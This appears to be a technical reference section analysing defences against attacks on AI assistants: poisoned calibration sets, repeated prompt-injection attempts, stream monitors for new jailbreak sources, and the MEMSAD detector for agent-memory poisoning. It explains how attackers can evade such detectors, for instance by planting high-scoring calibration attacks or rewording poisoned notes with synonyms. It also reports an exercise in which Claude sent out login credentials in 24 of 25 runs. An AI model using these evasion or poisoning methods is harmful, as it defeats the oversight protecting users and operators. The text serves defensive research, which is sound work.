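Recalibration gives attacks a new opportunity to get into the calibration set. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, calculate what happens to the false-positive rate. If the set contains $n_0$ clean inputs and $n_1$ attacks, then

$$P(\text{false alarm})\le\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F),$$

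where $F$ is the expected share of those attacks that score at or below the threshold. If $F$ is less than $1-\alpha$, the false-positive rate stays below its target. This is the usual case when the detector is reasonably accurate and the attacks weren't chosen to mislead it.

Suppose that 20 of the 199 calibration documents are attacks and that attacks always score higher than clean documents. The threshold for $\alpha=5\%$ is still the 190th-lowest score, which is now the score of the 11th-lowest attack. Eleven of the 20 attacks score at or below it, so $F=0.55$ and the bound is 0.05 − (20/180) × 0.40, or about 0.6%. A new attack of the same kind has a 10/21, or 48%, chance of exceeding the threshold, whereas a detector calibrated on clean documents would have caught every such attack.

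Araz and Spannowsky found the same effect in simulation, where contamination of 5% lowered the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%. They say that the method "fails safe", which is reasonable in physics, where the more serious error is announcing a particle that doesn't exist. For the company's assistant, the same effect is unsafe, because the detector becomes more lenient just when someone has managed to plant attacks. The operator sees fewer false alarms and may think the detector has improved.

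The false-positive bound fails if the planted texts have unusually low scores. If 20 of the 199 calibration documents score below all the clean ones, the threshold is the 170th-lowest of 179 clean scores, and the false-positive rate is 10/180, or 5.6%. With a fixed scoring function, no choice of planted scores can push the rate above

$$\alpha\,\frac{n+1}{n_0+1},$$

where $n=n_0+n_1$. Doubling the false-positive rate this way would therefore require about half the calibration set. An attacker might still want more false alarms so that the operator turns the detector off, but one who wants to evade it gains much more from planting high scores.

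Neither bound covers attacks in the data used to fit the detector. Araz and Spannowsky list such attacks as another way for the guarantee to fail. For example, if a detector scores inputs by their distance to the nearest stored text, every close copy of a stored attack scores near zero.

Deleting the highest calibration scores to remove attacks also removes some clean texts. If all 199 documents are clean and the operator deletes the top ten, the recalculated threshold has a false-positive rate of 9.5%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check the highest-scoring inputs, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only the confirmed attacks. In their experiments, this improved detection while keeping false alarms under control. The method depends on the reviewer recognising the attacks, which might be difficult with the small white text in Måløy's Word files.

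An automatic system can accidentally remove high scores from its calibration set if it recalibrates only on documents that its own detector has let through. A false-positive rate of 5% would rise to about 9.8% after one round and 14.3% after two, even if the documents did not change. Flagged documents that reviewers find to be clean have to go back into the calibration set.

### Repeated attempts

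A miss rate describes one attempt, but an attacker often needs only one success. If a detector has a miss rate of $m$ and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is

$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

With a miss rate of 5%, this is 64% for 20 attempts and over 99% for 100.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A fixed detector gives the same text the same score every time, so submitting one text 20 times is no better than submitting it once. Some attacks are also much easier to detect than others. Suppose half of attackers have a 10% chance of getting through on each attempt and the other half have none. The average miss rate is 5%, but only 44% of attackers succeed within 20 attempts, and no more than 50% ever will. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can have a higher chance of success than the formula for independent attempts gives.

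Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts, at least a fiftyfold increase. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives much higher rates for an earlier model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives more recent figures for Claude Opus 5, and VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 in different settings. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

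| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are all below those expected if attempts were independent, which suggests that some attacks were much harder than others. For Opus 4.7, the difference could come from rounding, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.05% would give about 5% after 100 attempts. The rows don't measure progress from one model to the next because the tests differ. In a coding environment, for instance, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. The rates are for whole systems, including the model's own resistance, not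 for a detector with a calibrated threshold.

An internal exercise at Anthropic is a more extreme example of dependence between attempts. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent login credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt, so after one success, the next was almost certain. According to Anthropic, a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect because the instruction came from the user.

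How much attackers can learn from repeated attempts depends on what they can see. Li tested language models that classify network traffic and return a set of possible labels. A threshold calibrated on clean traffic failed when the traffic was manipulated. Calibrating on traffic manipulated at random in the same way restored the guarantee, and an attack prepared on a substitute model did little further damage. But an attacker who could query the target model's score in each round lowered the share of sets containing the true label by up to 19 percentage points. Hiding exact scores and limiting the number of tries should therefore make evasion harder, though an attacker can still learn from whether an input gets through.

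Li also tried scoring only features that the attacker couldn't change, directly or indirectly. None of 180 attack attempts altered these features, but accuracy on clean traffic fell by 7 to 14 points. This approach would be hard to apply to a document, since the attacker writes all of the text.

### Monitoring a stream of prompts

A detector that judges each prompt separately doesn't use evidence from earlier prompts. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) combine evidence from a stream of attack prompts to determine whether the attacker is using a new method. They use "source" to mean an attack method applied to a particular language model.

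Their detector, Persist-3, takes the model's activations for each prompt and reduces them to at most 32 coordinates. For every known source, it computes the prompt's Mahalanobis distance from that source's mean and ranks it among the distances of calibration prompts from the same source. Each prompt therefore gets one p-value per known source, $p_k$. The evidence against source $k$ is $-\log p_k$, which is large when the p-value is small. Persist-3 averages this over the last ten prompts and takes the smallest average:

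$$C_t=\min_k\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t}-\log p_k(X_r).$$

It raises an alarm if $C_t$ is at or above the threshold at three consecutive steps.

The minimum prevents alarms for attacks that resemble any one of the known sources. Suppose there are two known sources and ten prompts arrive, each with a p-value of 0.5 for the first source and 0.01 for the second. The average evidence is 0.7 against the first source and 4.6 against the second, so $C_t$ is 0.7. If the p-values are instead 0.02 and 0.01, the prompts fit neither source, and $C_t$ is 3.9.

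Qian and colleagues compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream and corrects the p-values for the limited calibration data. They used 11 attack methods and four language models, treating one method at a time as unknown. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts, which either came from one known source throughout or switched from it to a different source halfway through. They set the thresholds using known sources only, allowing alarms on at most 1% of single-source validation streams and 5% of those that switched between two known sources.

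Persist-3 detected the unseen source in 45.8% of streams and SR-DKW in 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 test streams from a single known source. When the stream switched between known sources, Persist-3 raised alarms in 0.6% of cases and SR-DKW in 0.3%. Limiting a detector of SR-DKW's type to the last ten prompts cut the detection rate to 37.7%, so most of SR-DKW's advantage came from its longer memory.

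Persist-3's advantage is that its decision depends on only the last 12 prompts. An old source therefore stops affecting it 12 prompts after a switch, while old evidence may affect SR-DKW for much longer. This makes Persist-3 easier to analyse, but SR-DKW was the better detector on the measured error rates.

Both methods need the new source to differ from every known one. Across the 11 attack methods, Persist-3's detection rate correlated at 0.98 with the unseen source's margin over the threshold, measured against the closest known source. Qian and colleagues prove that detection becomes nearly certain as the window grows, provided this margin is positive. The guarantee is weak for a window of ten. With ten known sources and 99 calibration prompts for each, it is uninformative unless the average evidence exceeds the threshold by about 1.9, and the evidence can't exceed 4.6.

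They then added each monitor to an existing guardrail and replayed recorded attacks, including 1,729 that had originally succeeded. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream, such as to a stricter review. The trajectory detector of Zhang and colleagues intercepted 39.7% of the successful attacks on its own, 47.1% with Persist-3 and 49.7% with SR-DKW. For Prompt Guard 2, a trained classifier, the rate rose from 30.4% to 37.4% with Persist-3 and 40.0% with SR-DKW. These figures hold only if escalation always prevents the harmful answer. The monitors also escalated another 8% to 16% of all prompts in these streams, and only five to eight of every 100 extra escalations caught an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

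Persist-3 tests the null hypothesis that the prompts come from a known attack source, not that they are clean. An ordinary employee's questions about leave could therefore look like an unseen source, because they don't resemble any known attack. The experiments used only streams of attack prompts, so they don't measure how often this would happen. An operator would first need another detector to separate likely attacks from ordinary prompts. They could then use Persist-3 to notice when the attacks no longer resemble those used to measure that detector's miss rate.

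## Detecting poisoned agent memory by similarity to past queries

MEMSAD, Gowda's proposed detector for agent memory, flags notes that are unusually similar to users' questions, whereas detectors usually flag inputs that are unusually different from normal data. It checks each note once, before the assistant saves it.

### The score and the threshold

The detector can't see future questions, so it uses recent ones instead. Let $H$ be a list of recent queries, from which the oldest drops out as each new one arrives, and let $E$ be the encoder. The score of a candidate note $c$ is the average of its maximum and its mean cosine similarity to those queries:

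$$s(c)=\frac12\max_{q\in H}\cos\big(E(c),E(q)\big)+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{q\in H}\cos\big(E(c),E(q)\big).$$

A note aimed at one question has a high maximum similarity, and a note written to match many questions has a high mean similarity. To set the threshold, the operator scores a reference set of benign notes against the same queries and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. The detector rejects $c$ if $s(c)>\mu+\kappa\sigma$.

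Suppose $\mu=0.30$, $\sigma=0.08$ and $\kappa=2$, so the threshold is 0.46. Someone tries to plant a note with a false rule about leave. Its highest similarity to any recent query is 0.78, for "How many days of leave do I have?", and its mean similarity to all recent queries is 0.35. Its score is (0.78 + 0.35)/2 = 0.565, so the detector rejects it. The harmless note "works in the Lyon office" has a maximum similarity of 0.45 and a mean of 0.20, so it scores 0.325 and passes.

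The detector can also reject true notes, because a memory is supposed to hold notes that resemble users' questions. A true note that the employee has 12 days of leave left might have a maximum similarity of 0.74 and a mean of 0.33, giving it a score of 0.535, which is high enough for the detector to reject it. The score measures how likely the assistant is to use a note, and the assistant has to use a note for it to be either harmful or helpful.

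### Gradient coupling

Gowda's central theorem concerns an attacker who changes a note's embedding in small steps. Let $e$ be the embedding, scaled to length 1, and let $q^*$ be the recent query closest to it. The theorem defines the retrieval score as $R(e)=\cos(e,E(q^*))$. Suppose the detection score $D$ is an increasing function $g$ of $R$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla D=g'(R)\,\nabla R .$$

The gradient $\nabla R$ is the rate at which $R$ changes along each coordinate, so a small step $\delta$ changes $R$ by about $\delta\cdot\nabla R$ and $D$ by about $g'(R)$ times as much. Because $g'(R)$ is positive, both changes have the same sign, so any small step that makes the note look less suspicious also makes it less similar to the query. This is the sufficiency half of the theorem, and it follows almost directly from $D$ increasing with $R$.

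The necessity half covers the converse case, where $D$ doesn't always rise with $R$. There are then two embeddings such that the second is closer to the query but has a lower detection score. All embeddings of length 1 lie on a connected sphere, so the attacker can move continuously from the first to the second. This rules out some designs, but only for thresholds chosen to suit the proof, which sets the retrieval and detection thresholds at the first embedding's scores. An operator's real thresholds may lie elsewhere.

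A lower retrieval score also doesn't necessarily mean a lower rank. The reworded false leave policy described earlier fell below the alarm threshold but still outranked the genuine one. Coupling prevents evasion only if the similarity needed for retrieval is above the alarm threshold.

A more basic limitation is that $q^*$ is a past query, while retrieval depends on a future one. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the past query points at 0°, the poisoned note at 10° and the future query at 30°. The note's similarity is 0.985 to the past query and 0.940 to the future one. As the attacker turns the note to 25°, the first similarity falls steadily to 0.906 and the second rises to 0.996, so every small step lowers the alarm score and improves retrieval. The theorem is correct, but it covers this attack only if the two queries have almost the same embedding.

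The deployed detector has still weaker coupling, because it averages the maximum with the mean and so isn't a function of the maximum alone. Gowda acknowledges this and offers a directional version. If the gradients of the mean and the maximum don't conflict too strongly, then

$$\nabla s\cdot\nabla s_{\max}>0,$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the maximum similarity. In the experiments, this condition held for all six encoders. It means that an attacker who takes the steepest route to a lower combined score also lowers the maximum.

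A step that lowers the combined score can still raise the maximum, contrary to Gowda's conclusion. If the gradient of the maximum is (1, 0) and that of the combined score is (1, 1), their dot product is 1, so the condition holds. But a small step in the direction (1, −2) raises the maximum and lowers the combined score. An attacker can do this by making a note more specific, which moves it closer to one question and further from all the others. With the threshold at 0.46, a note with a maximum of 0.70 and a mean of 0.20 scores 0.45 and passes.

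### The certified detection radius

The theorem describes the direction of small changes, but an operator would like to know that the detector will catch a particular attack. Gowda offers a certificate for this. Let $\bar s$ be the highest similarity between any benign reference note and the victim's question, and let $s_{\text{adv}}$ be the poisoned note's similarity to the same question. According to the certificate, MEMSAD is certain to detect the note if

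$$s_{\text{adv}}-\bar s>\kappa\sigma+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a bound on the error in the estimated threshold. In the running example, with 200 benign reference notes, Gowda's formula gives $\eta\approx0.04$, so the poisoned note has to exceed the benign ceiling by 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20.

A poisoned note can be retrieved without this margin. If the assistant retrieves five notes, a poisoned note only has to rank above the fifth-best genuine one, so its similarity can be below the ceiling. If the best genuine note has a similarity of 0.60, a poisoned note at 0.61 ranks first, but the certificate applies only above 0.80. If the poisoned note's mean similarity is 0.25, it scores 0.43 and passes.

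The victim's question must also resemble the recorded history. In the main text, Gowda assumes only that the question is not an outlier, but the proof in the appendix assumes that it is part of the history. Gowda warns that a colluding user who manipulates the history can break the guarantee. Some of the attacks that MEMSAD is meant to stop work entirely through ordinary queries, so this is a realistic risk.

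The appendix doesn't prove the stated condition for the combined score. If the maximum has weight $\alpha$ and the mean has weight $1-\alpha$, the proof arrives at

$$\alpha(s_{\text{adv}}-\bar s)>(1-\alpha)\,\eta_{\text{mean}}+2\eta,$$

where $\eta_{\text{mean}}$ allows for the note's mean similarity being below the benign ceiling. With equal weights, the required margin is $\eta_{\text{mean}}+4\eta$. Gowda then describes the simpler condition as an equivalent that absorbs the extra terms, without deriving it.

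The two conditions aren't equivalent. Suppose the benign ceiling is 0.45, and the poisoned note has a mean similarity of 0.20 and a highest similarity of 0.66, to the victim's question. The note exceeds the ceiling by 0.21, more than the 0.20 that the certificate requires, and the assistant would retrieve it ahead of every genuine note. But its combined score is 0.43, so the detector accepts it.

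Using only the maximum doesn't fully repair the proof, because one step assumes that the benign ceiling is at least about as high as the alarm threshold. The ceiling could easily be lower if the memory has nothing on the question's subject. With a ceiling of 0.20 and a threshold of 0.46, a poisoned note at 0.44 exceeds the ceiling by 0.24 without triggering the alarm. Such a note is also the easiest to get retrieved, because no benign note scores close to it.

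Gowda's own results also cast doubt on the certificate. After an attacker replaced words with synonyms, the notes from one attack had a margin of 0.13, above the 0.08 needed for guaranteed detection, but 80% of them evaded the detector. The certificate can't be correct unless 0.13 is an average and most of the notes were below 0.08.

A detector that uses only the maximum similarity has a simpler guarantee. By definition, it rejects the note if the victim's exact question is in the history and the note's similarity to that question exceeds the threshold.

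### Calibration samples and a moving window

To find how many benign notes the threshold needs, Gowda assumes that benign and poisoned scores are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If their means are $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the separation is

$$\rho=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}.$$

The total error is lowest when the threshold is halfway between the means, where each error rate is $\Phi(-\rho/2)$ and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. More calibration data can't reduce this minimum. Gowda claims that a threshold set from $N$ benign scores needs $N=\Omega(1/\rho^2)$, meaning at least a constant divided by $\rho^2$, to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, and that MEMSAD matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

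The total error has its minimum at the midpoint, so its slope there is zero and the extra error grows with the square of the distance between the threshold and the midpoint. The proof treats the extra error as proportional to that distance, so its lower bound on the number of samples doesn't follow. The midpoint also depends on $\mu_1$, which can't be estimated from benign scores. MEMSAD's threshold, $\mu_0+\kappa\sigma$, is at the midpoint only if the operator happens to choose $\kappa=\rho/2$.

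The bound on the threshold's estimation error is more useful in practice. For $N$ benign notes and a failure probability of $\delta$, it is

$$\eta=\sigma\left(\frac1{\sqrt N}+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{2(N-1)}}\right)\sqrt{2\log(4/\delta)}.$$

With $\delta=5\%$, Gowda reports a bound of 0.044 for 50 notes and an observed error of 0.027. For 200 notes the figures are 0.022 and 0.014.

Overlap between benign and poisoned scores limits the detector more than calibration size does. For MINJA, an attack described below, Gowda estimates $\rho=1.93$. The preprint lists a theoretical minimum of one calibration sample to bring the false-positive rate and the miss rate to a combined 5%, and about three for MEMSAD at $\delta=5\%$. But in the same normal model, the sum of the two rates can't fall below 33%, however large the sample. Under that model, a threshold at $\kappa=2$ should catch about 47% of the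 MINJA notes, and the detector caught 40% in the main experiment.

People's questions change, so Gowda also considers how many recent ones to keep. If the window holds $m$ queries, the estimation error is about $\sigma/\sqrt m$. If typical scores drift by $\Delta$ per query, the error from outdated queries is about $m\Delta$. Setting the two equal gives

$$m\approx\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2/3}$$

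and an error that grows in proportion to $\sigma^{2/3}\Delta^{1/3}$. With $\sigma=0.08$ and $\Delta=0.00008$, the best window holds about 100 queries and each error is about 0.008. If the drift is eight times as fast, the window shrinks to 25 queries and the errors double. The calculation assumes slow, steady drift, which isn't how an attacker who can submit queries has to behave.

### Three attacks and five defences

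Gowda tested MEMSAD on a memory of 1,000 synthetic notes, such as reminders, preferences and facts. The encoder was MiniLM, a small open model that produces 384-dimensional embeddings. The assistant retrieved five notes for each of 100 target questions. Gowda used 50 benign notes to set the threshold.

The attacks differ in the access they need. AgentPoison needs write access to the memory and optimises a trigger phrase so that questions containing it retrieve the poisoned notes. MINJA uses ordinary queries to get the assistant to save poisoned notes itself. InjecMEM needs only one interaction and uses notes broad enough to match many questions.

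The next table gives the share of target questions that retrieved a poisoned note and how often a language model then carried out the attacker's instruction. The projected figures come from the papers that introduced the attacks, and Gowda measured the others. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals where the preprint reports them.

| Attack | Retrieved, measured | Carried out, projected | GPT-2 | GPT-4o-mini, text only | GPT-4o-mini, with tools |
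|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 68% | 90% | 20% | 48% (34–62%) |
| MINJA | 14% (13–15%) | 76% | 17% | 0% | 0% (0–7%) |
| InjecMEM | 7% (6–7%) | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% (0–7%) |

The preprint calculates overall success rates by multiplying the measured retrieval rate by the projected rate of carrying out the instruction. For MINJA this gives 11%, but using the rate measured with GPT-4o-mini instead would give zero. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has no safety training, so Gowda treats its figures as an upper limit. The AgentPoison retrieval rate applies to questions that contain the trigger; with ordinary questions it was 25%.

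Gowda compared MEMSAD with four other defences, which also check notes before the assistant saves them. The watermark defence rejects any note that lacks a hidden statistical pattern, which the operator puts into its own notes. Validation searches for suspicious phrases. The proactive defence flags notes with a high mean similarity to 16 fixed questions. The composite defence flags a note if the watermark defence, MEMSAD or the proactive defence does.

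| Defence | AgentPoison caught | MINJA caught | InjecMEM caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validation | 60% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Proactive | 100% | 7% | 60% | 1% |
| MEMSAD | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Composite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The composite's perfect detection comes from the watermark, since MEMSAD and the proactive defence together could catch at most 47% of the MINJA notes. The abstract nevertheless presents this result as confirming the theory. Gowda attributes the MINJA result to MEMSAD because MINJA gets around the watermark by making the assistant write the note. That is a good reason to expect the watermark to fail in practice, but it contradicts the table, in which the watermark catches every MINJA note. The composite's false-positive rate is also too low, because the composite flags whatever any of its parts flags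 and so can't have fewer false positives than the proactive defence alone.

The detection rates rest on few examples, because the attacks used only 5, 10 and 15 poisoned notes. MEMSAD caught 4 of the 10 MINJA notes, and the composite caught all 10. If the notes are independent, the 95% confidence intervals for MEMSAD and the composite are 12% to 74% and 69% to 100%, respectively. In other experiments in the preprint, MEMSAD detected 80% or 100% of MINJA notes, which Gowda attributes to different sets of poisoned notes and different calibration settings. The detection rate for InjecMEM ranged from 0% to 100% across six encoders.

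MEMSAD caught every AgentPoison note, with no false positives, when the query history contained the attacker's trigger. But the operator doesn't normally know the trigger before the attack, and triggered questions may not appear in the history until after the attacker has planted the note. The result therefore doesn't show that MEMSAD would have caught the attack in time.

The 20 trials with 1,000 benign notes each measured only false positives. MEMSAD produced none, and the 95% confidence interval for a single trial is 0% to 0.4%. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold at $\kappa=2$ would flag about 23 notes per trial, so probably few of the synthetic notes closely matched a question. In another of Gowda's experiments, the false-positive rate was between 9% and 14% with calibration queries from the right domain, and above 95% with random ones. The AUROC for MINJA was 0.914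 in both cases, so the random queries made the threshold wrong without affecting the ranking.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes MEMSAD's detection as near-perfect and says the algorithm needs access to a model's gradients. The algorithm needs only embeddings, and "near-perfect" fairly describes the composite or the test with a known trigger, but not MEMSAD with ordinary queries.

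A detector that misses some poisoned notes may do little to slow their spread. In a simulation of 20 agents with a shared memory, the poison reached every agent as quickly with MEMSAD at $\kappa=2$ as with no defence, because some of the original poisoned notes got through. Lowering $\kappa$ to 1 stopped the spread, but in a separate test on 200 notes, that setting flagged 10% of the benign ones.

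Having a language model read the notes worked better than MEMSAD. GPT-4o-mini made no errors when Gowda used it to classify 20 poisoned and 50 benign notes for each attack, but it took about 1.2 seconds per note, compared with about a millisecond for MEMSAD. The poisoned notes were easy for it to detect because they contained explicit commands, such as to override safety checks. Gowda suggests that innocuous wording might get past GPT-4o-mini but not MEMSAD, although replacing words with synonyms got past MEMSAD in 80% to 100% of cases.

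### Closeness, novelty and useful notes

Gowda's comparison with standard anomaly scores supports flagging notes for their similarity to queries rather than their distance from benign notes, at least for these attacks. The Mahalanobis distance from benign notes had an AUROC of 0.420 for AgentPoison, 0.694 for MINJA and 0.452 for InjecMEM, and flagged 96.4% of benign notes at its threshold. MEMSAD's AUROCs for the same attacks were 1.000, 0.914 and 0.816, though the AgentPoison result again depended on a known trigger. Another score based on similarity to queries did better than MEMSAD on MINJA, with 0.969, so the advantage comes from comparing notes with queries and not from MEMSAD's formula.

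Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, found a similar weakness in a filter that treats novelty as suspicious. Their benchmark tests ten language models with 1,227 attacks on agent memory. The filter scores a note mainly by how many of its words, addresses and other specific details are missing from trusted memory. It reduced the share of attacks that changed the model's behaviour from 62.55% to 43.39%. For single, openly harmful notes, the share fell only from 45.37% to 41.07%, while a filter that looks for conflicts with trusted notes reduced it to 4.77%. A false account number for a known supplier, for example, can contradict a trusted note without adding much that is new.

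Gao and colleagues didn't test similarity to queries, but some of their attacks would be hard for MEMSAD to detect. These attacks plant a note that has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the month-end report. If the window holds only the last 100 queries and nobody has asked about that report recently, the note may not be similar to any of them. A longer window would help, but it would also contain more outdated queries.

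How much harm false alarms do in real conversations is also unknown. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured other memory defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks. A language model that screened each message before the assistant saved anything blocked 9 of 2,250 (0.4%). A filter that judged notes each time the assistant retrieved them dropped only 2.2%, but because it judged the same notes repeatedly, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A check of a sample of 50 dropped notes found good reason to drop only two, and 26 of the other 48 were relevant to the question.

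Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy, although the experiment could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. MEMSAD's false positives may do more harm than those in Bhowmik's experiment, even at the same rate, because the notes it wrongly rejects are the ones closest to what people have been asking, and the assistant never saves them.

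## What rewording does to an embedding

Gradient coupling, the theorem behind MEMSAD, describes what happens when a note's embedding moves by a small step. An attacker who writes notes can move the embedding only by changing the words, and the new embedding may be close to the old one or far from it. No text lies halfway between "staff may carry five days" and "employees may carry five days", so changing that word makes the embedding jump from one point to the other.

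### Jumps between texts

A guarantee that holds for every image within a small distance of the original covers any attacker who has to keep the changes invisible. An attacker who rewords text has to keep the meaning the same to a reader, but this doesn't limit how far the embedding moves.

*LexiMark* (2025) describes marking texts by replacing words with synonyms, so that their owner can later check whether a model was trained on them. The cosine similarity between original and marked texts ranged from 84.0% to 99.9%, depending on how strictly the method chose the synonyms. For embeddings of length 1, the distance is $\sqrt{2-2\cos}$, so these similarities correspond to distances of about 0.57 and 0.045.

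A gradient gives how fast a score changes at the starting point. Multiplying it by the step predicts the change in score, with an error that grows roughly with the square of the step. For cosine similarity, the error can be about half the squared distance, which is 0.001 for the shorter jump and 0.16 for the longer one. For most of the scores in this reference's examples, an error of 0.16 is larger than the gap between the score and its threshold.

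A rewording can also jump across a region where the detector would flag a gradual change. Suppose a detector scores each text by its distance to the nearest clean text and flags scores above 3, and the clean texts lie at 0 and 10 on a line. An attack at 1 scores 1. Small steps to the right raise its score, which reaches 5 at the midpoint, so the detector would flag a gradual move to 9. A rewording that lands directly at 9 scores 1 again, and the detector never receives the points in between.

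If the detection score is an increasing function of the retrieval similarity, a change of any size that lowers one must lower the other, and no gradient is needed to show this. So if the detector uses only the maximum similarity, and the victim's question is the closest query in the history both before and after the change, synonyms can't succeed for the reason Gowda gives, which is that discrete jumps bypass the coupling between score and similarity. The deployed score doesn't have this guarantee because it also includes the mean.

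Gowda also argues that finding the smallest edit that evades detection is NP-hard for encoders built from linear pieces, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This is little reassurance, because an attacker doesn't need the smallest edit, and a simple search in the same preprint found rewordings that worked.

### The synonym-invariance result

Gowda's result limits how much synonyms can change both retrieval and detection. Let $\varepsilon$ be the furthest that replacing one word with a synonym can move an embedding of length 1. If $r$ replacements turn the note $c$ into $c'$, then

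$$|R(c')-R(c)|\le r\varepsilon,\qquad |s(c')-s(c)|\le r\varepsilon,$$

where $R$ is the retrieval similarity and $s$ is the detector's score. The proof is short. Each replacement moves the embedding by at most $\varepsilon$, so $r$ of them move it by at most $r\varepsilon$. The similarity to any fixed query can't change by more than the embedding moves, and neither can the maximum of several similarities, their mean, or the average of the two.

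Gowda puts $\varepsilon$ at 0.004. The reworded notes averaged 3.8 to 5.1 replacements, depending on the attack, and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ gives a bound of at most about 0.020. The measured similarities fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

Such a small fall can defeat the detector without affecting retrieval because the detector compares the note's similarity with a threshold, while the assistant compares it with the similarity of genuine notes, whose embeddings haven't changed. The reworded false leave policy described earlier lost 0.007 in similarity, so it fell below the threshold but still ranked above the genuine policy.

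The result also makes it harder to disguise notes that score well above the threshold, although Gowda presents a near-zero $\varepsilon$ as the source of the weakness. The false rule about leave in the previous section scored 0.565, which is 0.105 above the threshold of 0.46. If each synonym lowers the score by at most 0.004, it takes at least 27 replacements to get below the threshold. A few synonyms can therefore be enough only for notes that already score close to the threshold.

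The value of 0.004 is probably too low for a worst case. Even the closest pair of texts in LexiMark's results was about 0.045 apart, though those texts may have had more words replaced. A larger $\varepsilon$ would let more notes escape detection, but would also make it less certain that the assistant still retrieves them.

The evasion rates in the next table come from Gowda's test in which the attacker knew the threshold. The detection rates come from Gowda's separate comparison of MEMSAD with an extended version, MEMSAD+.

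| Attack | Evasion rate | MEMSAD, original | MEMSAD, reworded | MEMSAD+, original | MEMSAD+, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MINJA | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| InjecMEM | 100% | 20% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

If the two tests had used the same conditions, the evasion rate and MEMSAD's detection rate for reworded notes would add up to 100%, but they do so only for InjecMEM. For AgentPoison, the comparison assumed that the query history contained the attacker's trigger. Without the trigger, MEMSAD caught none of the original notes either, so the 100% evasion rate may have nothing to do with the synonyms. For MINJA, MEMSAD missed 80% of the reworded notes in one test and caught 80% in the other. Different sets of notes could explain this only if the result is very sensitive to the choice of notes.

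Gowda reports no change in how often the assistant retrieved the poisoned notes. The test partly guaranteed this, because it accepted only rewordings that kept a note among the top five. The retrieval rates for MINJA and InjecMEM also could not fall far, since they started at only 14% and 7%.

Other rewordings can disable an attack. Gowda also tested Mem0, a production memory system in which a language model rewrites each note before saving it. The retrieval rate fell from 100% to 0% for AgentPoison, from 14% to 0% for MINJA and from 7% to 5% for InjecMEM. AgentPoison depends on text optimised for a particular trigger, and the rewriting removed that text.

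### What character n-grams add

MEMSAD+ checks a note's character n-grams as well as its similarity score. A character n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive characters, so "leave" contains the three-character n-grams "lea", "eav" and "ave". The detector uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the relative frequencies of the note's n-grams differ from those in benign notes. The divergence is zero when the frequencies are identical. The detector flags the note if either the divergence or the similarity score exceeds its own threshold.

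Synonyms usually differ in spelling, so replacing a word should change the n-grams more than the embedding. Gowda proves that the divergence satisfies

$$D_{\text{char}}(c')\ge D_{\text{char}}(c)-r\,\delta_{\text{char}},$$

where $\delta_{\text{char}}$ is the largest change that one replacement can cause. This doesn't show that MEMSAD+ will catch reworded notes. It only limits how far the divergence can fall, and the limit becomes looser as $\delta_{\text{char}}$ grows. A common synonym could make a note's spelling more typical of benign notes.

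In the experiment, rewording the InjecMEM notes lowered MEMSAD's detection rate from 20% to 0% and MEMSAD+'s from 60% to 40%. The n-grams raised the detection rate for both the original and reworded notes, but they didn't reduce the drop caused by synonyms. They made no difference for MINJA. All the rates are multiples of 20%, as they would be with five notes per attack, so a 20-point drop may represent a single note.

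Gowda gives no false-positive rate for MEMSAD+, so the improvement is hard to judge. A detector that flagged 40% of all notes at random would do about as well on the reworded InjecMEM notes.

### Movement and overlap

A detector can miss a reworded attack because the encoder gives the new wording a different embedding, or because the attack resembles clean text in any wording. The table gives invented scores for three poisoned notes. The operator has 999 clean calibration scores and a target false-positive rate of 1%, so the detector flags a note if at most nine clean notes score at least as high.

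| Poisoned note | Original score | Reworded score | Clean notes scoring at least as high as the reworded note | p-value after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the assistant | 0.60 | 0.54 | 24 | 2.5% |
| Staff question with a false answer | 0.60 | 0.59 | 4 | 0.5% |
| False leave balance | 0.42 | 0.41 | 299 | 30% |

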